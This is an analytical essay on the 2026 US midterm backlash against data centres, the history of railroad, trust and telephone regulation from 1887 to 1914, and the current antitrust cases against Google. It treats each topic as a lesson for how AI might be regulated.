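On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after promising to halt new data centres. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had platforms that took a hard line on data centres.

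Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, reads the election results as a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview. Lundry (2026), who tracked the local votes on data centres in *Data Center Doldrums*, disagrees. He concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of the problem people could see and vote against. He also compares several surveys, whose results depend heavily on the question asked.

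| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% (23% crucial, 33% major) |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot.ai, the other half | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all, and only then how much | 33% influenced |
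| TrueDot.ai | The most important issue in the vote | 3% chose data centres |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low figure, but the 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample came from the question wording alone. In the NBC poll, about 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and nearly as many said the same of the cost of living. On this evidence, many voters cared about AI and data centres, but very few considered them the main issue.

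Opposition to having a data centre nearby was much broader. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed one nationally and in every Senate battleground. Lundry gives the CBS figures as 76 percent of all voters and 62 percent of Republicans. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but Republicans who objected to a local data centre mostly voted for their own party.

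*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by survey researchers, suggests that Republicans may have lost votes because of their links with an unpopular industry. The researchers' August survey found that 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a local data centre. Given that gap, opponents of data centres would lean Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republican candidates having turned against data centres too, so that the advertisements no longer set Democrats apart.

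### Local votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of them in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Published totals differ, partly because they count different things:

- Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts ballot contests, and finds that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, they must have voted down something that would have helped a data centre.
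- Lundry counts 47 measures, of which the restrictive side won 46. His tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, lists six measures that voters had decided earlier in the year, but these do not explain the higher total, because the tracker leaves them out of its November count.
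- Reason also starts from 41 measures but has the restrictive side losing two.
- Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, cites the Washington Post's count of places, which found at least 38 jurisdictions that approved bans or restrictions.
- Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes Semafor's figure of more than 30 localities in nine states, published the day after the vote.

Bonatesta and Lundry agree that the one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota.

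In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Across Lundry's 47 measures, the restrictive side averaged 79 percent in votes on specific projects and 78 percent in votes on complete bans, but only 51 percent in the five measures that set up a procedure without mentioning data centres. Grove City, Ohio, narrowly agreed to require a public vote on big developments. In Harwood, about three quarters of 430 voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Five measures are too few to prove much, but voters supported reviews and hearings much less than bans, and a public body needs those procedures if it wants to control a company without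 shutting it out.

A town can enforce a ban on data centres without much expertise, because a builder needs its permission and cannot hide the building. But the town cannot stop the industry from going elsewhere, and Newton expects the laboratories to move to other states or countries. A ban is also weak evidence of what rules voters want for AI models. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 percent named higher electricity bills and 15 percent named harms from AI.

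### Congress and social media since 2018

Social media offers the best evidence on whether this kind of anger becomes federal law. Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, says Congress spent about four years from 2018 being "performatively furious" at the companies. Mark Zuckerberg testified about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2020 the House antitrust subcommittee published a 450-page report recommending the separation of dominant platforms from businesses that compete on them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, brought Congress tens of thousands of pages of internal documents.

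Members of both parties turned the report into bills, but those that would have restricted the platforms' conduct never reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Congress passed two smaller parts of the package in December 2022. One helped fund the antitrust agencies by raising the filing fees for very large mergers. The other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. Newton's statement that the country has no new antitrust legislation is therefore slightly too strong, though neither law changed what a platform may do.

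The Kids Online Safety Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced in 2022, had better prospects. It would have given platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent their design from causing certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders didn't hold a vote that year, and some House Republicans shared civil liberties groups' concern that officials could use such a broad duty to suppress lawful speech. In November 2026 Newton wrote that the bill was still in limbo.

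The TikTok ban did become law. In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to sell it by the following January or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline until new investors took over the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. Techdirt points out that users never had to leave the app that politicians had called a security threat. It adds that a separate law sponsored by Hawley still bans ByteDance's TikTok from government devices, but that by July 2026 government lawyers had decided the administration could use the app anyway.

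Many people thought the TikTok ban was a bad law and were glad that nobody enforced it, but a president could stop enforcement of a good law in the same way. The ban had a clear rule, a deadline and heavy penalties, but it lacked an enforcer that the president could not overrule. The restrictions that did reach the platforms came from juries and state attorneys general.

### Why the anger produced so little law

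Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, blames several mistakes, beginning with the lack of a coherent goal. Everyone wanted social media to be "safe" without agreeing on whether that meant removing push notifications, removing personalised feeds, or preventing harassment. There were also questions about personal data, fraudulent advertisements, propaganda, and whether a president who tries to overturn an election should keep his account. Newton argues that each question needs its own answer, but Congress treated them all as one. He thinks it could repeat this mistake in AI legislation, because AI also raises many separate safety problems.

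The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously in 2025, supports his argument. It addresses one harm and sets an exact requirement for platforms, which must remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request. But the Kids Online Safety Act had a clear enough purpose to win 91 senators' votes and still failed to become law, so confusion about goals cannot be the whole explanation.

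In *Voters Handed Congress a Mandate to Confront Corporate Power and Technofascism*, Courtney Radsch (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research group, says that AI governance, break-ups, media plurality and press freedom "belong on the same agenda". Her reason is that all these disputes come from Congress's failure to restrain companies that exploit people's data and attention. She wants the new majority to investigate exclusionary deals and lobbying, pass enforceable rules on design and liability, and choose leaders who will stand up to the companies' influence inside the Democratic Party. She also wants to avoid another cycle of executives testifying with no follow-through.

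This account explains better than Newton's why bills with a clear purpose can die without a vote, though objections about free speech also counted against the Kids Online Safety Act. Its weakness is its long list. In *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen predicts that only the number of days in the year will limit investigations. A Congress that pursues every item at once could easily repeat the unfocused hearings Newton describes.

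The economics writer Noah Smith, who supported stronger antitrust enforcement for years, doubts the diagnosis. In Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, he accuses the movement of blaming corporate concentration for nearly everything. His main target is Barry Lynn, who heads the institute where Radsch works. Smith also recounts that the journalist Ezra Klein asked Teachout whether there was any issue that fighting monopoly could not solve. She suggested racism, then qualified her answer. Smith admits that Jonathan Chait, who reported the exchange, may have picked unrepresentative remarks, so he turns to the movement's record. The Biden administration stopped JetBlue from buying Spirit Airlines, and Spirit later went out of business, leaving 17,000 people without work. Antimonopolists also blamed grocery stores for high food prices, although those stores make very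 little profit.

Smith adds that economists still dispute whether companies' markups over cost have risen across the economy, and that several research teams have found falling concentration among employers in local labour markets. This is good evidence against blaming monopoly for social ills in general, but weaker evidence about Big Tech, because most of it comes from other industries. Smith's test, that a company without profits cannot control its market, also fits technology badly. Amazon made little profit for most of its first two decades while it built a marketplace that many sellers now depend on. Smith himself fears the "overwhelming power" that AI companies might acquire.

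### What the new majority can and cannot do

The election gave Democrats committee chairs, subpoena power and control of the legislative calendar, despite heavy spending by pro-AI super PACs. It also gave politicians of both parties a reason to fear the issue. These changes can get a bill written and brought to a vote, but Democrats still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to favour light rules because the administration wants minimal regulation. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Newton cites, is more optimistic. He expects Congress to pass a law on frontier models early in 2027 and thinks Trump could end up signing it.

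Voters have not settled which harms such a law should cover or who should check that companies obey it. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said that politicians who aren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who named data centres themselves. These voters want a say in decisions, and winning an election partly gives them one. But enforcing a law takes inspectors, engineers and lawyers, and Congress would have to fund them every year after the anger had faded. Until January 2029, they would also work under an administration that chose not to enforce the TikTok ban.

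## How railroads, trusts and the telephone company were regulated, 1887 to 1914

Congress passed its first laws against railroads and trusts with support from both parties, then left the officials enforcing them short of power, money or both. Reformers who want new laws for Big Tech cite these statutes more than any others. The statutes are also a good test of the claim that a law changes a powerful company's conduct only if some institution can observe that conduct, prove a breach and impose an effective remedy.

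### Railroads and the Interstate Commerce Commission

In the 1880s, several railroads might compete between two big cities while only one served the small towns along the way. That railroad could charge a farmer more for a short trip than it charged a large shipper for a long one over the same track. It might also give a big customer such as Standard Oil a secret rebate, a partial refund of the published price. Several states tried to control rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that only Congress could regulate traffic between states.

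Congress responded with the *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* (National Archives). It required "reasonable and just" rates, banned rebates, made every railroad publish its prices and forbade pooling, in which competing railroads shared out traffic or revenue. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which on paper had a good deal of regulatory capacity. Its five members served six-year terms, no more than three could come from one party, and none could own railroad shares. They could summon witnesses, demand a company's books and require detailed annual accounts.

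The weak point was enforcement. A farmer who thought a rate unfair could complain to the Commission, which asked the railroad for an answer. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Commission investigated, wrote a report and told the railroad to stop. If the railroad carried on anyway, the Commission had to ask a federal court for an injunction, and the railroad risked a fine of up to $500 a day only if it disobeyed the court. Congress set aside $100,000 for the Commission's work until June 1888. The salaries of the commissioners and their secretary alone came to $41,000 a year.

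Federal judges made this procedure even slower. They treated the Commission's findings as a preliminary report and let either side bring new evidence, according to the legal historian James Ely in *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, a symposium published by Kearney, Speta and colleagues. A railroad could therefore save its best evidence for the court. The Supreme Court approved the judges' practice in the *Alabama Midland* case of 1897.

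In another case that year, about rates from Cincinnati, the Supreme Court decided that the Commission could reject an unreasonable rate but could not set a new one. The justices pointed out that several states had expressly given their commissions the power to set rates, and that Congress had not. If the Commission rejected a rate of 50 cents, the railroad could charge 49 cents, and someone would have to file a new complaint to challenge it.

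The Commission lost fifteen of its sixteen Supreme Court cases about rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. An encyclopedia entry on *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway* likewise counts a single success for the Commission between 1897 and 1906. It quotes Justice John Marshall Harlan, who complained in dissent that the Court had left the Commission without authority to do anything "of an effective character". In 1903 the commissioners said that they could investigate and report, but that their orders had "no binding effect".

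Ely blames Congress more than the Court, because the Court had left Congress free to grant the missing power. He doubts that Congress was ever very serious about regulating the railroads, since a weak commission was enough to satisfy the public demand for action.

Nine years after the Cincinnati ruling, Congress gave the Commission the power to set maximum rates through the Hepburn Act, which became law on 29 June 1906 after Theodore Roosevelt had repeatedly asked for it. As Gordon explains in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*, the Commission could set a maximum rate only after a hearing in which it had condemned the existing one. Its orders took effect unless a court stopped them, so a railroad that objected had to obey or sue. The Commission could also prescribe how railroads kept their accounts, which made it harder for them to hide what they earned and spent.

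Congress gave no standard for a reasonable maximum rate. Gordon notes that this left the courts to apply their own rule that a railroad was entitled to a fair return. Judges could have used that rule to undo the reform, but in 1910, in a case involving the Illinois Central Railroad, the Supreme Court declined to substitute its own judgement for the Commission's on whether an order was wise. The following year the Commission refused large rate increases that eastern and western railroads had requested.

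The rule on published prices depended much less on a powerful regulator. Thomas Merrill of Columbia University, writing in the same symposium, explains that anyone could compare a bill with the published tariff. A dispute about unreasonable rates, by contrast, quickly became an argument about how to divide the cost of the track among different shipments. He credits compulsory tariffs with ending secret rebates.

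But this took a long time. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux 2019) cites a report by the federal Bureau of Corporations that found Standard Oil was still receiving what amounted to rebates long after 1887. The report helped persuade Congress to pass the Hepburn Act. In 1907 a federal judge fined Standard's Indiana subsidiary $29 million for taking illegal rebates, but an appeals court threw out the fine a year later.

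Merrill is less impressed by the rest of the system. He writes that almost all the tariffs piled up unread in agency offices, and that the companies remained free to decide what to offer and at what price. He thinks tariff filing spread to other industries because it created the "illusion of comprehensive regulation" at little cost.

### Standard Oil, the Sherman Act and the merger wave

Standard Oil's share of American oil refining rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent during the 1870s. Lamoreaux notes that the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 over the same decade. Critics therefore objected less to high prices than to Standard's use of its advantage in railroad charges to make rivals sell out. They also feared what it could do with its money in politics.

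Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, learned that Standard Oil had placed its shares under a board of trustees who controlled a group of firms, and he sued. Mark Hanna, a Republican organiser, wrote to him that such litigation was "a great mistake" for a man with a future in the party. Watson persisted and won in 1892, but the remedy had force only in Ohio. Standard dissolved the trust, reorganised as a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favourable, and kept its monopoly.

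The Sherman Act of 1890, a federal law a page and a half long, outlawed agreements that restrained trade between states and attempts to monopolise that trade. Federal prosecutors were responsible for enforcing it under the attorney general's direction, and Congress created no agency to help them. Injured competitors and customers could also sue for three times their losses, under a section reproduced in Sage American History's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act*.

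The government lost its first important case against a merger. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought four Philadelphia refineries, including that of E. C. Knight, and controlled nearly all the sugar refining in the country. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that manufacturing was not commerce, so Congress's power over interstate commerce did not reach the merger. Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2020), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, doubt that this ruling constrained prosecutors. Pennsylvania, where all four refineries were located, could have used its own corporation law against the merger. Government lawyers had also not documented any restraint on trade, so a stronger case might have succeeded.

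Prosecutors did better against cartels, in which separate companies agree on prices. About fifteen months before the Sherman Act, a group of western railroads had formed the Trans-Missouri Freight Association to control their rates. They told the Supreme Court that competition was ruinous in an industry with such high fixed costs and that they needed an agreement to keep rates reasonable. The Court ruled against them five to four in 1897. But Randal Picker of the University of Chicago, another contributor to the symposium, quotes the Commission's 1902 report, in which it found that the decision had "no practical effect" on how railroads operated. Similar associations still existed and did much the same work.

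The railroads also asked Congress to let them make legally enforceable agreements. In 1948 Congress exempted their rate agreements from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. AI developers who ask for a safety waiver are seeking a similar exemption, but no agency yet exists that could approve and supervise their agreements.

After 1897, competing companies appeared to break the law if they fixed prices together but not if they merged. Baker and colleagues think this difference may have encouraged mergers. Lamoreaux counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations between 1896 and 1904. By her conservative estimate, a third of the combinations began with more than 70 percent of their market. William McKinley, president for much of this period, brought three antitrust cases, none against a manufacturer.

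### How investors reacted when Roosevelt replaced McKinley

An anarchist shot President McKinley on 6 September 1901, and Vice President Roosevelt, a critic of the trusts, became president eight days later. Congress, the courts and the attorney general stayed the same. Baker and colleagues used the change of president to estimate how much investors thought a president's attitude to enforcement was worth.

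They collected daily prices for 28 railroads and 20 industrial companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Half had recently taken part in a merger, which made them more exposed to the Sherman Act. They calculated each company's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what general market movements would predict, and compared the merged companies with the others on four days when news about the presidency reached the market.

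| September 1901 | News | Average change in share prices | Abnormal return of merged companies relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | McKinley shot | −6.2% | −1.75 points |
| 9th | Doctors expect him to survive | +3.3% | +1.97 points |
| 13th | He is close to death | −5.1% | −1.41 points |
| 16th | Roosevelt has promised to continue his policies | +4.9% | +1.97 points |

Investors had already absorbed the shock of an anarchist attack, so the second fall, on the 13th, probably reflects the prospect of a Roosevelt presidency. The result held after accounting for company size, exposure to foreign trade and links to McKinley's biggest donors.

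The experiment has limits. Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what a president later does. The sample is small and excludes Standard Oil because the New York exchange did not list it. Roosevelt could also have worried investors for reasons that happened to affect merged companies most.

To check this last possibility, the researchers looked at Roosevelt's first antitrust suit. The banker J. P. Morgan had helped put two competing railroads, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern, under a holding company called Northern Securities. The administration kept its plan to sue secret until the attorney general announced it on 19 February 1902. After the announcement, the companies whose shares had suffered most from bad news about McKinley's health again did worse than others.

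In the published version of the study, Baker and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to "more aggressive enforcement of existing law". Congress had considered 45 antitrust bills in the twenty years before the assassination and rejected nearly all of them. Prosecutors had the same statute in 1902 as in 1900, but by 1902 the president wanted them to use it.

### Money, information and the break-ups

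Roosevelt still needed people to enforce the antitrust and railroad laws. In February 1903 Congress gave the attorney general $500,000 for enforcement, five times the Interstate Commerce Commission's first appropriation. The money paid for special lawyers and investigators. Congress also let the government move important antitrust cases quickly to the Supreme Court. A new assistant attorney general took charge of enforcement that year.

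Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in the same month. The Bureau could make companies other than railroads produce documents and testimony, but it could not order them to do anything else. The president decided which of its findings to publish.

In March 1904 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Northern Securities violated the Sherman Act. This established that the government could challenge a merger, at least one between railroads. The practical effect was smaller, because the holding company gave its shareholders stock in both railroads, and Morgan and his partner James J. Hill remained powerful in each.

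The government sued Standard Oil in November 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in May 1911. Standard became 34 companies, and its shareholders received a proportionate stake in each, so John D. Rockefeller was still the largest owner of companies that were supposed to compete with one another.

In the same decision the Court adopted the rule of reason. Price-fixing by separate companies remained illegal in itself, but to win a case against a single large company, the government had to show that the company had set out to exclude others from the trade. Lamoreaux rejects the later view that this was a test of harm to consumers. She points out that the chief justice did not try to measure such harm and listed the methods Standard had used against its competitors.

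Roosevelt had wanted to separate good trusts, which grew by making something better or cheaper, from bad ones, which grew by shutting others out. Meatpacking is Lamoreaux's best example of how hard that was to do. Gustavus Swift developed a refrigerated railroad car that could carry beef from Chicago to the rest of the country, which made good fresh meat available all year. Later, Swift and the other big packers colluded to keep out new competitors. Whether Swift ran a good trust therefore depended on the year and the practice. Google's history raises much the same problem, since it won its users with a better search engine and only later faced charges of excluding rivals.

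Congress tried to solve the problem in 1914 by regulating business practices. The Clayton Act banned some practices when they reduced competition, such as making a customer promise not to deal with a competitor. It also restricted mergers, although until 1950 a company could avoid the restriction by buying a rival's factories instead of its shares. The Federal Trade Commission Act created a permanent agency, the FTC, to decide which other methods of competition were unfair. Lamoreaux explained in an interview, *Are Past Anti-Trust Approaches Appropriate Today* (2024), that many people had found the rule of reason too vague and wanted Congress to do more.

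The courts soon limited the FTC, which had absorbed the Bureau of Corporations, as they had limited the railroad commissioners. In *FTC v. Gratz* (1920) the Supreme Court held that judges, not the agency, had the final say on what counted as an unfair method of competition.

Lamoreaux also gives a reason to think enforcement can work without many court victories. She says companies grow more careful when antitrust authorities become active, because they do not want to attract attention, so even "saber-rattling" is useful. This weakens the claim that a law needs proof and a remedy in every case. But she adds that the authorities should also bring some prosecutions, and the merger wave under McKinley suggests that companies may merge more freely when they expect none.

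### The telephone company

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) owned the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones. It bought up independent local companies, often refused to connect others to its long-distance lines, and in 1909 acquired a large stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company.

In 1910 Congress passed the Mann-Elkins Act, which put interstate telephone and telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission and required them to charge reasonable rates. The act gave a federal agency authority over the prices of electronic communication for the first time. But the commissioners spent most of their time on railroads and paid little attention to telephone rates. Most calls were local and fell to state regulators anyway.

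The Justice Department had more effect. In 1913 it brought an antitrust suit over AT&T's purchases in the north-west, while the Interstate Commerce Commission began its own inquiry. That December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general offering that the company would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines. The government accepted the offer, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

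AT&T thus gave up one of its two networks without a trial. But it still dominated the telephone business, and its promise not to buy competitors did not last. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them, and the Commission approved nearly all of AT&T's requests.

By the middle of the century the Bell System controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T also owned, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which considered Bell vital to national security, lobbied hard against this. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that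 a court can enforce. AT&T stayed whole but had to license all its existing patents without charge and keep out of other industries.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the 7,820 patents that the decree opened up. Inventors normally cite the earlier patents they build on, so the researchers compared other companies' citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own. Over five years, the decree raised citations to Bell's patents by about 17 percent. The increase was about 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only 6 percent among large, established companies.

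None of this increase came in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. A rival could now use Bell's technology to make a telephone, but the Bell companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. In other industries Bell did not control the customers, so a new company could use the patents and sell what it made. In the study's final version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that the gains outside telecommunications lasted.

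The decree was a conduct remedy that did a great deal of good but did not fix the problem that had prompted it. According to research on the decree, compulsory licensing cannot open a closed market unless new companies can also reach its customers. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

### Reform, business strategy or theatre

Some historians doubt that any of this was a victory over big business. In two books from the 1960s, Gabriel Kolko argued that much Progressive Era regulation originated with the regulated industries. *A New Gilded Age* (Rincon Cruz, 2021) summarises his argument that railroads wanted federal regulation because their private cartels kept collapsing and they preferred Washington to state legislatures where populists were strong. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, which favours a similar reading, names the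 head of the New York Central Railroad and his attorney as early supporters of a regulatory commission.

Rincon Cruz offers dividends as evidence. In 1888, 39 percent of railroads paid a dividend, at an average rate of 2.1 percent. By 1910, 67 percent paid one, at an average rate of 5 percent. But the Commission could not set railroad rates until 1906, so regulation probably did not cause most of this improvement. The railroads were also recovering from the depression of the 1890s, which had bankrupted many of them.

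Kolko is right that railroad leaders asked for federal help, but they wanted enforceable agreements to share traffic, and Congress banned such pooling. They then spent two decades fighting the Commission in court, which suggests that it did not serve them. His argument fits the later period better, when the law protected railroads' rate agreements from antitrust suits.

In *New Democracy* (2022), the legal historian William Novak argues that Americans built a modern regulatory state between 1866 and 1932, and that historians who look for a strong central bureaucracy overlook much of it. States and cities had long restricted private business in the public interest, and reformers extended this tradition through the idea of the public utility. On this view, the Interstate Commerce Commission's early defeats mattered less than the precedent it set, which Congress and the states later applied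 to electricity, gas, telephones and broadcasting. That precedent didn't help a shipper who paid an unfair rate in 1895, but Novak's account explains why the early laws were worth having even while they were weak.

Others think trust-busting was mostly a performance. Thurman Arnold, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Folklore of Capitalism* (1937) that antitrust cases turned public anger into a harmless ceremony while large companies kept growing. A year later he took charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division and brought more cases than any of his predecessors. Rincon Cruz calls the heroic account of trust-busting a myth and objects to a 2021 executive order in which President Biden praised Theodore Roosevelt's administration for breaking up the trusts and giving "the little guy a fighting chance".

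Rincon Cruz relies partly on research showing that Standard Oil did not sell at a loss to ruin its competitors. That rebuts one popular accusation but doesn't contradict Lamoreaux, who attributes the company's rise to railroad rebates. The continued influence of Morgan and Rockefeller after the break-ups is better evidence that the remedies were weak. Still, investors in 1901 had money at stake, and they are unlikely to have marked down merged companies if they expected enforcement to be only symbolic.

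### The years between law and enforcement

The delay between a law and its first substantial result depended on the law and on what officials tried to do with it.

| Law and target | First substantial result | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, railroad rates | Power to set maximum rates, 1906 | 19 years |
| Sherman Act of 1890, cartels | *Trans-Missouri* ruling, 1897 | 7 years |
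| Sherman Act, mergers | *Northern Securities* ruling, 1904 | 14 years |
| Sherman Act, Standard Oil | Break-up, 1911 | 21 years |
| Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, telephone rates | A dedicated regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, 1934 | 24 years |

The figure for cartels makes regulation look more effective than it was, since railroads went on coordinating their rates after they lost their cases. The causes of delay also differed. The railroad commissioners lacked a legal power that only Congress could give them. Antitrust prosecutors used much the same statute in 1911 as in 1890, but by then they had money, investigators, a route to the Supreme Court and presidents who wanted results. The telephone companies' regulator had legal authority but little time to spend on them.

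Competitors weakened Standard Oil's hold on the market before the government did. By 1911, new companies such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up on Texas oil, and Standard's share of refining had fallen from about 90 percent to about 64 percent.

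## Antitrust cases against Google, Meta and Amazon

Congress now funds investigators for federal antitrust enforcers. In 2024 the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had about $660 million between them, and both can demand internal documents from companies and question executives under oath. Between October 2020 and September 2023 they brought four monopolisation cases against Google, Meta and Amazon, two under Donald Trump and two under Joe Biden. By December 2026 they had won two and lost one, the fourth had not reached trial, and no court had ordered a break-up.

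### What the government has to prove

Under the Sherman Act, a monopoly is illegal only if the company won or kept it by shutting others out. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta reviewed what the government had proved against Google's search business:

1. **A market.** Mehta accepted that general search engines form a market of their own, as do the text advertisements beside their results.
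2. **Power in that market.** Google's share of general search rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, and was nearly 95 percent on mobile devices. No genuine rival had emerged.
3. **Exclusionary conduct.** Google paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. Half of all American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered.
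4. **Harm to competition.** The contracts kept rivals from getting the searches and data they needed to improve, and let Google raise advertising prices without meaningful constraint. Google argued that the contracts also benefited users, but Mehta rejected this.

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020. The trial began almost three years later, after both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, and Judge Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. Both sides had asked him to deal with remedies separately, so the case went through six more months of evidence gathering and a three-week hearing. He announced the remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December.

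The second round also required Mehta to predict how a market would develop, whereas a judge normally decides what happened in the past. He wrote that courts should approach such predictions with "a healthy dose of humility", and that looking into the future is "not exactly a judge's forte".

### The search remedies

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. If that failed, it wanted Google to sell the Android operating system too. Mehta refused it all. He thought the government had overreached on Chrome and Android, because Google had not used either to impose its illegal restraints. He also feared that a ban on payments would harm consumers and cripple some of the companies that receive them.

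Google wanted a three-year order that did little more than ban exclusive contracts. Mehta thought this too weak, since Google would keep the advantages in quality and data that the contracts had helped it build. He imposed six years of conduct remedies. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) still allows Google to pay to be the default, but limits each agreement to one year. Google must also give approved competitors some data on how people use its search engine, and a list of the pages in its index showing when it found each page and last checked it. Competitors can license Google's search results for five years, but for no more than 40 percent of their American queries in the first year. The limit then falls, to push them to build their own search engines.

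Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to stop Google's payments to be the default search engine. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state enforcers warn that without a ban, Google will use the profits from its past violations to buy future defaults. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides have jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December.

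### How generative AI entered the search case

No witness at the 2023 trial said that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing, eighteen months later, chatbots had become a central topic. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, doubted that established search companies could seriously challenge Google to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, but thought that AI companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might.

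Google used this to argue for restraint, saying that competition in generative AI was intense and that further restrictions would unfairly hold it back. Mehta partly agreed. He saw well-funded AI companies as better placed to challenge Google than any search engine had been for years, which made him more cautious about banning payments. But he did not accept that AI had already solved the problem. Microsoft believed AI had helped Bing catch up in quality on desktop computers, yet Bing had gained no new default deals and, as far as Mehta knew, no market share.

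Mehta therefore also treated AI as a market to protect. Google objected that chatbots had not been part of the original case, but he relied on the Microsoft litigation of the early 2000s, in which a court had extended remedies to newer technologies that could threaten the monopoly in a similar way. His ruling bars Google from requiring phone makers to install its Gemini assistant to get its app store, and from paying them to leave out a rival chatbot. AI developers can also qualify for the search data. Tim Wu told Chicago Booth that protecting a possible AI-based successor to Google may be the most important result of the case.

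Google can still win this market without exclusive contracts. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models to power a new version of its Siri assistant.

### Google's advertising technology

When someone opens a news site, software auctions the advertising space on the page while it loads. Google makes DFP, the program most large publishers use to offer their space, and runs AdX, an exchange where the auctions take place. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both kinds of product and tied DFP to AdX.

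Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Google had also adopted dozens of policies to favour its own business. One of them, Last Look, let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own.

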